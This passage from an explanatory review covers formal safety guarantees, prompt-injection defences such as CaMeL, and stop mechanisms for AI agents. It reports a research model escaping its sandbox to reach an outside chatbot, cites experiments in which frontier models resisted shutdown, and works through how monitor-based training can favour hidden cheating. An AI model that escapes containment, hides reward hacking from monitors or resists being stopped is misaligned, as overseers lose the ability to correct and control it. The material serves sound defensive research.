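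- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require that the chance of a blackout stay below some limit.
- The verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

A shield is a small example of this design. The verifier can check the AI's proposed actions one at a time, so it can treat the AI as a black box and doesn't need to analyse its parameters. This answers one objection that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*: even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for current tools to verify.

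Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the three-part design moves the problem to the world model, and somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson makes the same point at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof didn't cover a short circuit or the landing. Dickson cites estimates that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for around a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only to about 40%.

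Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Proponents of formal proof have suggested DNA synthesis machines that provably never make anything dangerous. But Dickson argues that precisely predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body, with some 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's co-authors, argues that a model can be reliable without being precise. A model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature, much as a braking shield can assume the worst plausible brakes. To show that a virus can't infect people, the reply suggests checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which doesn't require simulating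 a human body. This check would also block some useful gene therapies.

That answers the demand for a complete simulation well, but it checks for "unable to enter cells" instead of "harmless". It doesn't cover DNA that someone inserts into human cells with a gene-editing tool, which Dickson also mentions. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that current science could manage even the chemistry.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least

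(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at one in 10,000, this guarantees a 90% chance of staying safe over 1,000 steps, but only 0.02% over a day at one step per second. The reply to critics suggests proving safety over short periods and keeping a simple backup controller ready. This makes the proofs easier, but model errors can still add up over the day, so the system also needs a monitor that detects when the model no longer matches reality.

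People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, where nobody can audit it. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable, and suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case. That may leave many useful actions for an AI that runs a power grid, but it leaves almost none for a chatbot, because some reader could misuse nearly any answer.

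The reply concedes much of this. It says the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and software. Dickson's strongest objections are to claims broader than these. The reply also argues that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that the three-part design at least requires people to write them down.

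### The British programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024. According to the programme's current thesis, Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme first set out to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann, another author of the position paper, now runs it.

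ARIA has cancelled a phase of the programme that would have developed specialized AI for writing models and proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of these skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to its open-source tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where it is now spending £22 million on eight projects, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has £59 million in total and will end in late 2027. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely.

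ARIA attributed these changes to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so they don't show that the critics were right about the physical world. But the new projects deal with software and hardware, and both critics accept that formal proof is useful for software. ARIA will therefore test the more ambitious claim about the physical world less than it originally planned, although some earlier projects continue, including one on the supply of medicines.

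### When AI writes the proofs

Verified software worked before AI could help to write it. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle was that the work of proving grew too quickly with the size of the system. AI can take over much of this work without anyone having to trust it, because a small program called a kernel checks every step of a proof and rejects faulty proofs, whoever wrote them. Dalrymple adds that a kernel is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, because the proof must cover all cases.

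The kernel can't check whether the specification matches what people intended. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and an AI could supply a correct proof. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, so ARIA is also funding tools that search for hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Rice's theorem still applies to faster provers, and they can't prove a property for which no proof exists.

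People also need to know that a proof describes the machine they are using. Dickson asks how anyone could be sure that the machine's circuits match those in the proof and contain no back door. The reply to critics proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which people would also have to trust.

AI can help to write specifications and world models too, but a mistake or deliberate deception in them could pass through the kernel unnoticed. The reply therefore recommends that human experts write the world models with help from narrow AI systems, and that people remain able to audit them. This approach still requires some of the slow human work that AI was supposed to remove.

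## Guarantees and stop mechanisms for language-model agents

Most agents in use in late 2026 run on language models. The model reads a request, writes text that calls a tool such as a database or a mail program, reads the result and continues until it finishes the task. The theorems about what agents learn from interruptions don't cover these agents, but some proofs about the program around the model do, because they hold however the model behaves.

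### Where the learning theorems stop applying

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then usually adjust it with policy gradient methods. These are a kind of policy search, and Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can be made safely interruptible. Cullen and colleagues used a policy gradient method called RLOO, in which the language model attempts the same task several times. RLOO makes the choices in an attempt more likely if that attempt scored above the average of the others.

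Interruptions can bias such a method. Suppose a coding agent can do a job in two ways. Method A succeeds 90% of the time and method B 60%, and success earns 1 point. Method A uses a sensitive server, so a supervisor stops half of those runs at random, and a stopped run earns nothing. A then earns 0.45 on average and B still earns 0.6. If p is the agent's current probability of choosing A, the average training step pushes toward A in proportion to

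p(1 − p)(reward of A − reward of B)

At p = 0.5, this formula gives +0.075 without interruptions and −0.0375 with them. Training with interruptions therefore makes A less frequent, even though A is the better method when nobody interrupts the agent. Q-learning can leave out the effect of an interruption because its target uses the best next action, whereas this formula uses only the reward that each run actually earned.

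Developers could drop the stopped runs from the training data. That works here because the supervisor stops runs at random, but it would introduce a new bias if the stops depended on how a run was going.

Switching to Q-learning wouldn't restore the guarantee either, because the guarantee's other conditions fail. An agent's state includes all the text it has read and written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. The set is finite, as the theorem requires, but the agent will almost never see the same long text twice, so it has to generalize from similar texts. Each update to its neural network also changes what it does in other situations.

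The theorem also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A model that samples its tokens can give every possible command some chance, but a 20-token command whose tokens each have a probability of 1% comes up on average once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Common sampling settings rule out unlikely tokens altogether. Training also ends after a finite number of steps, usually far too few to rely on a result that holds only in the limit.

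A third difference is the information the agent starts with. A Q-learning agent can start with any values in its table, because endless exploration corrects them, and it learns about interruptions only by being interrupted. A language model's training text already includes material about off switches and shutdowns, so developers can't assume the model will act as if interruptions didn't exist just because they never interrupted it during reinforcement learning. Cullen and colleagues cite several recent experiments in which frontier models resisted shutdown or correction in toy settings.

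They also note that most proposals for agents that accept shutdown are hard to implement with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. The exceptions they name are safe interruptibility, Hudson's corrigibility transformation and their own same-length preference training.

Shields avoid these problems because they don't depend on how the agent learned. But a classical shield needs a model of how the world responds to each action, and nobody has such a model for all of a person's email and the web. Designers of language-model agents have instead restricted where information may go.

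### One request, step by step

These designs address the danger of prompt injection. A web page or email that an agent reads can contain instructions, and the model may follow them as if they came from its user. Developers can train models to resist such instructions or filter the text that models read, but neither method guarantees protection.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the planning of a task from the reading of untrusted text. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, a privileged model plans, a quarantined model reads untrusted data without access to tools, and an interpreter checks every tool call. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the request "Send a summary of all job applicant info to Julie on Slack". They gave it to a team of three agents, but a single CaMeL agent with access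 to the database and to Slack would handle it like this:

1. The privileged model sees the request and a description of the tools. It writes a short Python program that queries the database, has the result summarized and sends the summary to Julie.
2. The interpreter runs the query and stores the result in a variable, with a record of where it came from. The privileged model never sees the contents.
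3. The quarantined model reads the applicants' details and returns a summary. If one application contains an instruction, it may distort the summary, but this model has no tools with which to carry the instruction out.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the designers' policy. If the policy allows applicants' details to go only to the hiring team and Julie isn't on it, the interpreter blocks the message.

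This protects control-flow integrity, which means that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The privileged model writes the program before anyone opens the database, so nothing in the database can add a step to it. The data can only determine which of the program's existing branches runs, such as one that sends Julie a different message if there are no applicants. The proof doesn't require either model to behave well, just as REVEL's proof doesn't require its neural network to.

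Control-flow integrity doesn't ensure that the plan is a good one. If the privileged model misunderstands the request or pursues a goal of its own, the interpreter will still run the resulting program, and only the policies on individual tools can block its actions.

### When agents call other agents

In many systems, one agent now delegates parts of a task to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail for the team even if every agent runs CaMeL. Text that one agent handles as untrusted data can reach the next agent as part of its instructions, which that agent's privileged model reads. They prove that this can happen in any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass on what a tool returned. El Mhamdi and colleagues found a similar problem with interruptions, where a learning rule that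 was safe for one agent was not enough for several.

The remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. The other carries data, which isn't passed to the receiving agent's privileged model. Each agent's plan then depends only on trusted information. Replacing every call in the first agent's plan with the called agent's plan produces one plan for the whole team, so the original argument applies.

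The proof assumes that the interpreter really does catch every dependency, and CaMeL's interpreter, on which multi-CaMeL builds, misses some.

### A theorem about the program around the model

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* how this can happen. Suppose a program starts with the note "rich" and changes it to "not rich" unless a secret account balance is above some threshold. The interpreter marks a value as secret only when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the balance is above the threshold, the note doesn't change and stays public, so anyone who reads it can learn that the balance is above the threshold.

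Garby and colleagues designed a small agent programming language that closes such gaps. Every value carries labels, which can include U for untrusted and S for secret. When a program combines values, the result gets all their labels, so a summary of a secret record and an untrusted web page carries both. A payment tool can then reject anything labeled U, and a tool that posts to a public page can reject anything labeled S.

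The theorem establishes a property called noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. If two runs differ only in data an observer isn't allowed to learn about, whatever the observer can see has the same probabilities in both runs, except that one run may fail to finish. Noninterference is stricter than control-flow integrity, which lets untrusted data choose between branches. The proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean, and the theorem describes the same interpreter that calls the language model.

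In this design, even a model under an attacker's complete control can do only what the tools' checks allow. The guarantee therefore depends on the tools' developers, who must label every source correctly and place a check on every sensitive action. *SPA* (2026) makes a similar point about systems with detailed rules for each tool, whose guarantees depend on the quality of each rule.

Some tasks can't be done under these rules. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill and the amount appears only in an untrusted file, untrusted text has to determine the payment. The language therefore lets a plan "endorse" particular data, or treat it as trusted. The model has to write the endorsement into its plan before it reads the data, where a reviewer can find it, but the guarantee no longer protects against what that data contains.

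### What the guarantees cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that one agent divides among four specialists. On 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for those two.

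Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to write its whole program before it receives any data, so it can't add a step when a result makes one necessary. Sometimes a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for others, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. A stronger model can account for more of these problems in its plan, which probably explains its smaller loss.

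On a second benchmark, with 949 attacks on each model, an average of 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5, so the guarantee gave GPT-5.5 no added protection on this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding much from GPT-5.5's result, because attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

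These experiments left out the policies on individual tools, so they measure only what is lost by using a fixed plan. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with and without its policies on 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with Randori, an agent written in their own programming language. Randori runs its program on a simulated bank before running it on the real one.

| Agent | Tasks solved, GPT-5.2 | Tasks solved, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
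|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL with policies | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |
| Randori without endorsement | Not tested | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

Adding policies eliminated almost half of CaMeL's successes. Randori succeeded about as often as CaMeL without policies, but with only 16 different tasks, each of these success rates is uncertain by around 20 percentage points. The results also aren't fully comparable, because Randori may endorse data. Both successful attacks on Randori came from a task in which the user asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and an attacker had written the file. Without endorsement, both the attack and the task failed, because a rule about where information comes from can't distinguish an honest bill from a fraudulent one in the same file.

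Later designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness. *APPA* (2026) reports that its agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of their tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 protected runs. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) analysed many arrangements of agents and tools without running a language model, and found that some features of the arrangement correlated closely with the loss of usefulness (correlations of up to 0.96). More densely connected arrangements tended to lose less.

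### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

Operators who want to end a task already under way need a stop mechanism, because restrictions on information don't help them do this. The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes interruptibility one of its ten principles for managing AI agents. Under this principle, developers build the stop mechanism, the organizations that use the agent decide when to intervene, and whoever controls the agent's environment has to reverse its effects where necessary. The last duty matters because stopping an agent doesn't restore a file it has deleted.

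An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 showed how a stop can fail without any fault in the switch. A research model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitoring model raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and someone ended it manually two and a half hours later.

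On November 9 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to its models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation, gets an identification number when it starts. The job sends this number with every model request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or monitoring system orders a stop, the engine refuses all further requests from that job. If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests from all jobs.

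OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because individual teams write the code for their own jobs and change it often. The engines are few and uniform, and every request has to pass through one. The check therefore doesn't depend on how the job's code or the model behaves.

A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. A model that writes 100 tokens a second could produce another 3,500 in that time. The 35 seconds begin when Control Room receives the order, so in the September incident Control Room would have shortened the last two and a half hours but not the first 18 minutes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the job's ordinary code may keep running after the stop, though without new output from a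 model. If an agent has already started a program that deletes files, Control Room won't stop that program.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents such controls as layers that can each fail. Because OpenAI can't yet fully rely on its models' alignment, it trains frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the containment so that staff can find the gaps first. OpenAI says that tighter security in its research environments has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

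### Whether the model has learned to mind

Control Room is the separate emergency switch that Orseau and Armstrong's framework lacks, but it does not answer their question of what an agent learns from being stopped.

Whether an agent learns to avoid being stopped depends partly on how training scores a stopped attempt. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 points on average and cheating earns 1. A monitor stops 80% of attempts at open cheating and 10% of attempts at hidden cheating. If a stopped attempt earns nothing, open cheating averages 0.2 points and hidden cheating 0.9, so training favours hidden cheating even though the off switch works every time the monitor triggers it.

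If the program leaves out stopped attempts, both kinds of cheating average 1 point. The agent then has no reason to hide its cheating, but it still has a reason to cheat. By Langlois and Everitt's argument, this failure is better than hidden cheating because people can see it.

OpenAI therefore also tests how reliably its monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before release. These tests can show that a model has become harder to monitor, but they might miss a model that avoids interruptions openly and harmlessly, like the warehouse robot that stays indoors. To detect that, developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, interrupt only one, and compare what the copies do once the interruptions stop. This experiment would test whether the model meets Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility, but it would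 roughly double the cost of that stage of training.
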